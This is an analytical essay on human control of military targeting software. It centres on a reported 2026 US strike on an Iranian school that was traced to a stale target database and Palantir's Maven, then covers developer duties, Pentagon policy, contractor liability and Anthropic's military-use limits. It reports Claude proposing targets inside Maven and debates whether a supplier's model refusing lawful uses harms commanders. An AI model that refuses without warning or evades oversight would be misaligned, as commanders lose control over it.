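A commander may also exercise control before any target appears, by limiting what a system can do. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen argues that a weapon's autonomy always has limits, just as human rationality does, and that the limits on autonomy make meaningful human control possible.

His examples include Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns that defend ships against incoming missiles as a last resort. They were designed in the 1970s and use no AI. Operators activate the guns and set minimum and maximum values for features such as a target's speed and angle of approach. The gun then finds and attacks whatever matches, while people supervise and can disable it. A missile may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, so an approval button would give an operator very little control. Setting the limits an hour earlier gives the operator time to think and several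 values to choose from.

The same argument applies to loitering munitions like the Harpy, which circle over an area and attack a given type of target, such as enemy radars. Under US policy these weapons count as autonomous even if an operator can override them. A commander who confines such a weapon to a small area for a short time may have more influence on the result than one who spends nine seconds approving each of 5,000 proposals.

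Suppose a munition searches for launchers along a road that 400 lorries use every hour, and that it mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. In two hours it would make 0.8 such mistakes on average. If the commander limited the search to 15 minutes, the average would fall to 0.1. If those 15 minutes were at night, when only 20 lorries an hour used the road, it would fall to 0.005. Both limits reduce the number of lorries the munition encounters, while its error rate per lorry stays the same.

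The main objection is that people set limits using what they know at the time. If a football match ends early and the road fills with buses, the commander's estimate is no longer correct, and a weapon without a working abort will keep searching. A limit can also be wrong from the start. Schraagen notes that the ships' guns will destroy friendly aircraft that match the settings, and the Patriot shootdowns showed how easily a system can misclassify a friendly aircraft. He also warns that a large search area increases the risk to civilians in populated places, and a broad class of targets increases the risk of false alarms.

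Limits set in advance are much better suited to targeting incoming missiles over open sea than people in a city. A sensor can directly measure an object's speed and angle, which help show whether it is a missile. No measurement that direct shows whether a man is a fighter, and a commander can't weigh the harm to a family in advance without knowing that the family will be there.

Decision-support systems can still use such limits alongside individual approval. A commander could have the software hold back any proposed target within 200 metres of a school, or any whose supporting facts nobody has checked for a year, until a person has looked into it. The first rule would work only if the school were in the database.

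## The strike on the school in Minab

In February 2026, the US military's main target database still listed a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful armed force. Because of this error, a rule that held back targets near schools would not have protected it.

American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, on 28 February, the first day of the war. It was a Saturday, when the Iranian school week begins, and TribLive reports that the building was full of young children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News cites Iranian state media, which reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, and Amnesty International, which put the toll at 156, including 120 children.

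The missiles apparently landed where planners had aimed them. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The mistake was therefore in identifying the target, and a targeting screen can help people catch mistakes of that kind.

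### What is known, and from whom

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March under a general from outside Central Command. The general submitted a first version of his report in April, and Central Command had held it since, according to Cohen's July CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed more study. Other sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the findings from the interviews, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

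In October, unnamed sources said that top officials meant to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian regional site relaying The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike were still not public. This source is weak, but it is the latest dated sign that the report remains unpublished. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Since the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is ongoing, those 30 days might not start for a long time.

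Without the report, most of what is known about the decisions comes from people who would not give their names.

| What is reported | Who reports it |
|---|---|
| Walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by about 2017 | Commercial satellite images |
| An analyst noted changes in 2019, in a system with no link to the main database | Unnamed officials, in the Los Angeles Times and earlier Bloomberg reporting |
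| Senior commanders bypassed warnings that target data was out of date | Three unnamed people, on CNN |
| They did so for "expediency" | Two of those three people |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag stale data | Unnamed officials from the investigation, in the Los Angeles Times |
| Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes | People involved in the investigation, in the Los Angeles Times |
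| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed officials from the investigation, in the Los Angeles Times |

Several news outlets repeat these claims, but they draw on the same sources. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* attributes to Bloomberg the findings that also appear in the Los Angeles Times, and every account of the bypassed warnings goes back to CNN's three sources. The claim that the US was responsible has broader support. For a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people, two of whom confirmed that the initial investigation pointed to the US military.

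### How the record stayed wrong

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound, according to Straight Arrow News. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Gizmodo notes that NBC News puts the separation earlier, roughly 15 years ago. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch, and play markings on the ground.

The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier Los Angeles Times report, says that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. People reviewed the Minab building several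 times, but nobody corrected its entry.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the football pitch and the painted walls were already there. A reviewer who looked carefully and did not assume that the image showed a base could have noticed them without a newer picture, unless the image was too coarse. The record may also have combined a picture from 2019 with a much older label, since CNN's sources say that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was over ten years old.

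### The last days before the war

The administration wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. According to Berliner Zeitung, staff reassessed and cleared more than 1,000 possible targets in a few days, work that had once taken weeks or months. Aydogan (2026), relaying CNN, reports that analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites unverified. This order makes sense for keeping track of where targets are, but analysts who follow it may miss a change in how a building is used.

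The Minab record in the database still had its old, incorrect label when Maven processed it, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. No public evidence shows that a model picked out the school or misread a picture of it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that AI decided on the attack by itself.

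About three dozen people took part in the process before the first missile was launched. Lawyers checked whether the target was lawful, and specialists estimated the civilian harm. The responsible commander had to decide whether the intelligence and the precautions were sufficient, and investigators found that the answer to both questions was yes.

Berliner Zeitung points out that the 36 people did not all check the building's classification for themselves. People who read the same wrong label tend to make the same mistake, however many there are. If each person had had an independent 10 percent chance of noticing the school, the chance that all 36 would miss it would have been about 2 percent. Even the estimate of civilian harm was probably based on the same label, in which case it would have left out the pupils.

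According to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's target-development platform alerted users when old records needed to be verified again, but commanders set the alerts aside. "It was obviously old info," one source said. Yet some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, and the investigators did not know why they expected this.

These two accounts are compatible if the alerts appeared in the database software but not in Maven, or if the commanders saw them and the staff did not. The reports don't establish which screen showed the alerts, what they looked like, how many records had one, or whether the school's own record did, although two of CNN's sources say that ignoring the warnings contributed directly to the strike.

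An unflagged record would have looked checked to staff who expected Maven to flag problems. This is an error of omission caused by automation bias, but it would be unfair to blame it on carelessness alone. A screen that listed "age of intelligence: not checked by this system" would have corrected that impression.

### Whether a different interface would have stopped it

If the 2019 note had appeared beside the Minab record, it would have given a reviewer a reason to open the picture and something to look for, and the football pitch was visible in it. The note may not have contained the word "school", because the reports describe remarks about modifications to the site. A reviewer could easily have dismissed a note about a new wall, since armies build walls too. Albergotti cites military experts who say that Central Command would have taken the site off its list if anyone had identified it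 as a school.

Linking the analyst's note to the target record would probably have had a better chance of stopping the strike than making the record's date more visible, because the note would have distinguished this record from all the other old ones. The developer could strengthen this link by letting an analyst's objection change the target's label, so that "Revolutionary Guard facility, disputed 2019" would appear on every screen and in the commander's one-page report. Someone would still have had to act on the objection, and they might not have, since earlier reviewers left the entry uncorrected.

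According to CNN, the commanders already knew their information was old. If most fixed sites on the list were equally out of date, a large red date on each would have given them no reason to worry more about the school than about the base beside it. The date would have been more useful to the staff relying on Maven, because it would have shown them that nobody had done the check they assumed had been done.

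A block, unlike a warning, would have held the record back until someone met a condition. A block that only required ticking a box marked "verified" would probably have failed, because the commander did much the same thing by answering yes to the question about intelligence. A stricter block could require a picture less than 90 days old and a named analyst's statement of what the building is used for now. An analyst writing that statement about Minab would have had difficulty overlooking the playground.

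There may have been time to check the outdated records. If 500 of the 1,000 records were out of date and each took half an hour to check, the work would have taken 250 hours, or just over a day for 20 analysts on 12-hour shifts. The true number of outdated records is not public, and obtaining a new image can take far longer than studying it. But commanders could also have left the unverified buildings for the second day, and removing a single school from the list would not have lost them the surprise they wanted.

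Any block needs an override for cases such as a launcher that is about to fire. Commanders who set aside warnings to deliver a list on time might have used the override just as freely. Requiring a second officer's signature and a written reason for each building would make the override tedious to use 500 times, but no interface could stop a headquarters that was determined to go ahead.

### Three explanations

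| Explanation | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The screen failed to carry the doubt | Why so many people passed a record that an analyst had questioned, and why staff waited for a flag that never came | Why commanders who reportedly saw warnings went ahead |
| Commanders saw the doubt and overruled it | Why alerts that existed had no effect | Why the entry stayed wrong for years when nobody was in a hurry |
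| The data and the staff cuts were decisive | Where the wrong label came from, and why nobody was assigned to look for civilians at the site | Why nobody corrected the entry before the cuts, and why the existing alerts did not prompt a check |

One argument for blaming the interface is that Maven's map merges so many sources that it can easily seem to contain everything the military knows. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, calls the map a "common operating picture", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The 2019 note was in a system outside the main database, and nothing suggests that it reached Maven by another route. Eight or nine separate programs would have reminded users that information might be elsewhere, but would also have made it slower to find.

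Several people hold the command responsible. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. American doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. The bypassed warnings would be the strongest evidence against the commanders, but CNN's sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether they belong to an organisation that would otherwise share the blame, such as the one that maintained the database.

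The cuts affected the teams that the Pentagon set up to reduce civilian casualties, as Congress had directed in a 2019 law. The Biden administration expanded the work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the teams checked that targets were military, helped draw up no-strike lists that included schools, and suggested smaller weapons. About 200 people once did this work, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that number by about 90 percent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News reports that the command later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign.

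Officials from the investigation say that none of these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine. It includes mapping the civilians around a target, a different task from confirming that the target is on the list. A reviewer looking for the nearest school would have relied less on the label than the other reviewers did. But one team of ten could hardly have studied 1,000 sites in a few days, and the officials say it is unclear whether reviewers would have raised the alarm.

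The strike would not have happened without the wrong label, but the label alone does not explain it, because any database with thousands of entries will contain some that are out of date, and later checks are meant to find them. If CNN's account is right, those checks failed mainly because of the decision to proceed despite the alerts, and the cuts removed a check that might have worked without any alert. The interface added to the problem by giving staff a false idea of what Maven was checking. If CNN's account is wrong, or if the alerts never reached the people who approved this particular record, the interface was a much larger cause. Publishing what each reviewer saw at the time of approval would settle most of this.

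In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who had missed the changes or failed to enter them, rather than AI. That fits what later came out about the database. But the software may still have contributed to the error, because a system can give people the false impression that it has checked something.

### The duty to verify

Human Rights Watch (2026) bases its assessment on the customary rule that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. According to Just Security, a legal journal, the preliminary inquiry's core finding was a targeting error caused by the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated coding of the site. The strike may still have been unlawful even if it was an error, because the duty to verify is meant to catch such errors.

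The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed in this duty, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission found the school clearly recognisable as civilian and saw no sign of military use. It also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The mission is not a court, and the US government rejects its assessment. Amnesty International also called the strike unlawful, and said that Iran should move civilians away from military sites where it can.

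Much depends on whether a check was feasible, and the evidence that it was is strong. The changes were visible in commercial satellite pictures, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The target was a fixed building, and the United States chose the day the war began. In the commanders' defense, one could reply that they had to prepare more than 1,000 targets without losing surprise, and that feasibility applies to the whole operation rather than to one building studied in hindsight. This argument supports a short delay in checking some sites better than it supports striking them unchecked.

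The design of the screen also affects the legal case. If the software displayed an alert about this record and an officer dismissed it, a log of that click would be evidence that the officer knew of the doubt. If the alert appeared only in another program, the same officer may have made an honest mistake, and the question would be why the command had set up its systems that way. A developer who records what was on the screen at each approval therefore also protects careful officers, because the record can show that no alert appeared.

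### The checks added to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, according to one unnamed person cited in the Los Angeles Times. These functions look for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Palantir denies that its software was at fault.

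Nobody has published how many anomalies the new checks have caught or missed, or how often they raise false alarms. It is also unclear what information they can access. Software that compares a record only with the main database would have missed the error at Minab, because the contradicting information was in a different system. To catch a similar error, it would need access to that system's notes or to an independent source. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing records with public services such as Google Maps, The Decoder reports. The checks could also compare old and new satellite images of every fixed site, rather than only when someone notices something odd and requests a comparison.

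The new checks also give staff more reason to expect warnings from Maven, which could lead them to check less themselves. If the software catches only some errors, more could then get through than before.

False alarms also matter. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are wrong, and the software catches 16 of them but also flags a tenth of the 980 sound ones. Staff will then see 114 flags, 98 of them false. At ten minutes per flag, clearing them would take 19 hours, or less than an hour each for a team of 20. A commander in a hurry might see only that six in seven flags were wrong. The published accounts don't mention whether a flag from the new checks stops an approval or can be dismissed with a click, like the alerts that commanders are said to have set aside in February.

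## What developers owe commanders

Palantir added its new checks to Maven only after the strike on the school in Minab. Whether it should have built them earlier depends on what a developer owes the officer who approves a strike. One answer is that it owes whatever the contract lists. The argument for a broader duty has four steps:

1. Commanders answer for the strikes they approve.
2. Nobody can fairly answer for what they could not see or change.
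3. The developer largely decides what a commander can see and change.
4. So the developer owes commanders a design that makes it possible to command.

### Objections to the argument

In practice, commanders are often not held responsible. The Pentagon's inquiry into the 2018 strike that killed a woman and her daughter in Somalia found nobody at fault, and about three dozen people took part in the process that led to the Minab strike, enough for each to blame someone else. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, write that responsibility for legal judgements rests with humans and cannot pass to a machine. Weak enforcement doesn't change who ought to be responsible, but it does mean that fairness to commanders can't be the only reason for better interfaces.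 Much of the argument has to rest on the danger to civilians.

Navies traditionally hold a captain responsible when a ship runs aground, even if the captain was asleep. This harsh rule gives captains a reason to train their crews and choose reliable officers for the night watch. Holding commanders responsible for everything their software did might also make them more careful about when to use it. But the comparison fails where commanders have no influence over the software. A captain can replace a poor navigator, while an officer at Central Command cannot rewrite the code that merges two sensor scores into one. It is fair to hold that officer responsible for deciding to rely on the software, but not for a date the software did not display.

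The developer decides some of what a commander can see and change, because a specification rarely settles every default and threshold. If the contract asks for "a ranked list of weapons", someone at the developer may still decide whether the ranking for T-114 takes account of the families next door. This claim is the easiest to dispute, though, because the military writes the specification, owns the data, assigns the staff and sets the deadline. If a commander gets only nine seconds per proposal, the interface is not the cause.

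The developer's duty should therefore be greater when the developer makes more of the choices. When the military dictates a feature, the developer still knows how the software behaves and owes a warning if the feature is dangerous. If the developer is a government agency, the military owes this duty to its own commanders.

If the first three steps are true, it would be fair to stop blaming commanders for what they could not see, but that alone would not protect the people in the next wrongly labelled building. The developer can also often remove a hidden danger with less effort than anyone else. If reviewers need a minute per record to look up a date that the software could display, 1,000 records a day will take them nearly 17 hours.

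### The interface clause in American policy

Armed forces have adopted many principles for AI, but Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) note in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* that organisations often struggle to turn such principles into concrete actions. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is more specific. It requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

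The previous version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), had nearly the same clause, but with "traceable" feedback instead of "transparent". The 2023 version adds an example of an understandable interface, one that clearly shows which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The staff who expected Maven to flag old data lacked this kind of information. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that the new version also requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain.

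It is unclear whether any of this covers Maven. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and Maven is software that recommends targets. But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators or prioritise them, which is much of what Maven does. On a narrow reading, the directive does not cover a program that shows T-114 on a map at headquarters, but it may cover the same program if it sends the coordinates straight to a jet's fire-control computer. Either way, the person who approves the strike needs a readable screen.

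The directive's strictest check applies only to some autonomous weapons. Before the military fields one of these, three senior officials must verify that tests have shown its interface, training and procedures allow appropriate human judgement. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, but the interface clause and the testing rules still apply to them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver provision does not cover the interface clause.

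In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move the operator from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

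A presidential memorandum in June then gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, so an update was due around early September. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the disputed definitions instead of replacing them. The most useful update for commanders would state plainly that the interface clause covers software that proposes targets. The clause matters more if operators only monitor, because an attack then goes ahead unless someone notices a problem on the screen.

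### Legal reviews and international commitments

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol obliges states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. Blanchard and Bruun find it unclear how far this obligation applies to decision-support systems. The ICRC argues that it applies if the software is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. Maven would probably meet the second condition. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including modified ones.

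A legal review may miss a bad interface. Hiding a record's date is not unlawful in itself, so a lawyer who looks only at the software's functions could approve a screen that hides the date of every record. To catch the problem, the lawyer would have to ask whether a commander can use the screen to verify a target in the time available.

The Pentagon is also speeding up some reviews. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises. Lawyers should finish a review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. ExecutiveGov mentions no such requirement for approvals, so the procedure may make approving easier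 than rejecting, as a targeting screen does if it requires a written reason only for rejections. Hurrying is reasonable when drones are attacking a base, and under the memo, delivering a system counts as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely.

If the Pentagon extended this approach to targeting software, much would depend on what counts as a material change. A developer could lower the threshold for a solid red icon from 0.60 to 0.50 by editing one number. Vehicles that are as likely to be lorries as launchers would then look the same as near-certain launchers.

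International commitments are less specific. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative, is not legally binding. Under it, states should test their military AI, train users in its limitations and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but it does not specify what a user must see. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the UN expert group in Geneva deals only with autonomous weapons. An agreement from its 2026 talks would therefore not directly cover software that proposes targets to a person. As of June 2025, no international forum was dedicated to decision-support systems.

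### Requirements that an armed force could test

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Britain's defence laboratory show how to turn "meaningful human control" into requirements for engineers. They draw on a NATO research group that drafted example requirements for six dimensions of control. One requires a system to give a trained person "sufficient time" to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Each project has to replace "sufficient" with a measurable value and choose an acceptance test, often a trial with users. Boardman and McNeish think the design stage may affect human involvement more than any other.

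The table applies the same method to the weaknesses seen in the shootdowns, the experiments and the Minab strike. The last column compares each requirement with the American directive, the legal reviews, the Political Declaration and the NATO examples.

| Requirement | Possible test | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable system status | After five seconds with the screen, operators can say what the system is doing and will do next | The directive's interface clause |
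| Stated limits | Operators can name the checks that the system does not make | The directive requires training on limitations, but no notice on the screen |
| Visible data age | Operators find the oldest unconfirmed fact in a record within ten seconds | None |
| Working override and abort | An abort order reaches the aircraft while it can still turn back | The directive requires clear procedures for deactivating functions, but sets no time limit |
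| Alternatives kept open | A commander can switch from the jet to the drone without rebuilding the plan | None that binds; a NATO example asks for freedom of choice |
| Notice of software changes | Operators can say what the last update changed | The directive requires retesting, but no notice to operators |
| Records for review | An investigator can reproduce the screen that the commander saw | The directive requires auditable technologies and data sources, but no copy of the screen |
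| Trials under time pressure | Trained reviewers catch a set share of planted errors at wartime pace | The directive requires realistic testing, but sets no pace |

The directive's rules help a commander only if they cover the system the commander uses. Even when they do, no rule in the table requires a screen to show how old its information is, although an outdated record put a school on a target list.

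According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and the teams remain fully accountable for code that an AI writes. These records would show an investigator how programmers produced the software, but not which icon the commander saw beside T-114.

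Saving a copy of the screen at each approval would take little storage. At one megabyte per copy, 5,000 approvals a day would fill five gigabytes, roughly the size of a film. Officers who knew about the copies might act more defensively, but the copies would also protect those who had been careful.

Trials with users need enough planted false proposals to measure how reliably reviewers catch them. Suppose the contract requires reviewers to catch 80 percent of false proposals at wartime pace. In a trial with only eight false proposals, reviewers who really catch 60 percent would catch seven or eight, and so pass, about one time in ten. With 40 false proposals, they would pass less than one time in a hundred. The reviewers should be the people who will use the system, because the developer's own staff already know where to look, and they should be tested late in a normal shift.

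Future officers seem to want several of these features. In 2021 Galliott and Wyatt, at the Australian Defence Force Academy, studied how the design of autonomous weapons affects junior officers' trust in them. The most important features were robust, transparent and reliable decision-making and a meaningful way for operators to monitor the weapon. Ease of use and the officers' feelings about using such a weapon were smaller barriers to trust.

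The study also asked about five more specific features, which would show who had authorised a robot's actions, what it planned to do, how much risk it would take in targeting, whether it had understood a command, and how confident it was. The last four could help a commander before a strike, while the record of who gave the authorisation is mostly useful afterwards.

The study collected opinions about autonomous weapons and did not measure how well anyone used one. Officers may ask for a confidence score and then misread it. Still, the study gives developers a reason to doubt that officers will reject a detailed screen just because it takes more effort.

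### Who should tell users what the system does not check

Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information in Maven. This division makes sense for the data itself, because an intelligence agency can find out what a building is used for and a software company usually can't. If Palantir had to guarantee the intelligence, it would also need the power to correct it, and few governments would want a company to decide which buildings in Iran are barracks.

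The division is less convincing when it comes to how the data appears on the screen. The same two people said that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from the contract. An operator has probably never read the contract and learns what Maven does by using it. So a developer may have no responsibility for a wrong label and still owe users a notice that the software has not checked it. Palantir's later checks suggest that it could have built something similar before February, but not that it had a duty to. (American courts generally do not accept a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, partly because that would discourage repairs.)

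Another view is that several groups share the duty. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) focus on integrators, the people who fit an AI system into an organisation's existing work and make sure that users understand what it displays. The paper is about AI advice on whether to go to war, not about targeting, but the role is similar. Müller and colleagues observe that when something goes wrong, people usually blame "design faults" or "user error" and forget the integrators.

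Integrators also face conflicting wishes. Müller and colleagues cite American military planning software from 2003, whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the richer method the tool offered. Doing only what such users asked might remove detail they would need in an unusual case. An integrator who knew both the software and the work could keep the simple method as the default and teach users when to use the richer one.

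It is hard to say who Maven's integrator is. CSIS calls Palantir the prime software integrator, while Müller and colleagues think that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office leads this work in the US military. The Los Angeles Times reports that Palantir employs several former senior military officials, some with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, to keep the software running. These employees might have noticed that staff expected Maven to flag old data. The reporting does not show whether any of them did, or whether correcting such a misunderstanding was part of their job.

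Müller and colleagues recommend minimum standards for integrators' responsibilities, mandatory training, and organised discussions between integrators and users. They also warn that powerful users can overrule integrators, or dismiss those who are outside consultants. A Palantir employee could be reluctant to tell a general that his staff misunderstand Maven, because the general is a customer.

When several groups share a duty, each may assume that another has carried it out. An armed force can reduce this risk by naming who is responsible for each part. For T-114, the intelligence agency would keep the date of the depot entry correct, the developer would display it, the integrator would test whether staff notice it, and the commander would decide whether a four-year-old entry is too old.

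One could also hold developers fully responsible for every foreseeable way their designs mislead people. Blanchard and Bruun point out that these systems deliberately simplify the battlefield, so harm may come from a design choice rather than human error or a technical limitation. Full responsibility would give developers a strong reason to test their screens on tired and hurried users. *Responsible by Design*, a 2025 report by an international expert commission on military AI, offers only non-binding advice.

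Making developers fully responsible would also have bad effects. A developer held responsible for every missed error, but not for delays, would probably flag nearly every record, and staff would learn to ignore the flags. Commanders who dismissed a clear warning could blame the developer for not making it clearer. The developer would also be responsible for how many reviewers there are and how much time they get, which the military decides. A shared duty, with a named owner for each part, would better match what the developer and the military each control, as long as the developer's part includes stating honestly what its software does not check.

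### Contractors in American courts

American law falls far short of making developers fully responsible. The leading case, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), concerned a Marine helicopter that crashed off Virginia. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure, and because other equipment obstructed its handle. His complaint was partly about an interface, since Boyle could not use a control he needed.

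The Supreme Court ruled that a maker of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the maker warned the government about any dangers that the maker knew of but the government did not.

For a targeting screen, the result could depend on how detailed the contract was. If the Pentagon approved a drawing of the screen that showed no dates, the developer would have a strong defence. If the contract asked only for "an intuitive map", the defence would be weaker, because the developer itself chose to leave out the dates. The condition about warnings gives developers a reason to report dangers they know about but not to look for others, and a developer that never tests its screen on tired users will have less to report.

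Victims of a strike have even less chance of winning damages. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and companies that had built Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Congress has kept the government immune from claims over combat in wartime, and the court reasoned that suits against weapons makers would defeat the purpose of that immunity. Courts have since disagreed about how far contractors share this protection, for example when they break the military's instructions. Families in Minab would have little chance of winning a suit over a badly designed screen if a court followed the reasoning in *Koohi*.

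Lawsuits are unlikely to succeed, so the contract is the military's best way to enforce developers' duty to commanders. An armed force could withhold payment until trained reviewers pass a trial like the one with 40 planted errors, and could require the developer to give notice of every update that changes what a symbol means.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

Developers sometimes restrict what the military may do with their systems, as Anthropic did before its dispute with the Pentagon. If developers owe commanders a design that keeps their options open, they should not remove lawful ones. This argument at first seems to count against Anthropic, because American policy allows autonomous weapons that pass the required reviews.

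The Pentagon argued that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose. In a democracy, elected officials and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and a company's managers have no mandate to make that decision. A supplier with a veto might also use it at the worst moment. For example, if an enemy jams the radio link to a drone protecting a convoy, the commander may have to choose between letting the drone act alone and leaving the convoy undefended.

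Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that mass domestic surveillance threatens citizens' rights. The reliability argument fits the developer's duty to state limits. Stating a limit does not take over the commander's job, just as a crane maker that sets a maximum load does not take over the site manager's. A ban on fully autonomous use narrows the commander's choice of methods, but it protects the commander's control over each strike by keeping a person's approval in the process.

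The limit on surveillance needs a different defence, because Anthropic would object to surveillance even if a model were perfectly reliable at it. The objection is a moral one, about what the customer might do. Companies may generally refuse work on moral grounds, but they can't claim to be refusing for the commander's benefit.

Above all, commanders need to know what limits a developer has placed on a system before they depend on it. If the contract states that a model may not run a weapon by itself, planners can look for another system for that task. If the model refuses without warning during an attack, or an unannounced update makes its answers worse, the commander has no time to find a replacement. A developer that objects to a use should therefore state the limit in the contract and on the screen, and should not enforce it through a hidden change.

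Other companies' models have reportedly replaced Claude in Maven, so commanders have probably lost few options in the long run because of Anthropic's limits. The Pentagon's case would be stronger if only one company had a usable model.

By 1 October 2026 a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A court can uphold the government's power to exclude a supplier without deciding whether the supplier's limits were reasonable. Because of the new command, other developers will probably face the same question about autonomous weapons. The blacklisting may discourage them from saying openly what their systems cannot do reliably, which would leave commanders worse informed. The Pentagon could reply that a supplier who may refuse lawful orders is a risk to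 a system every combatant command uses, whatever the supplier's reasons.
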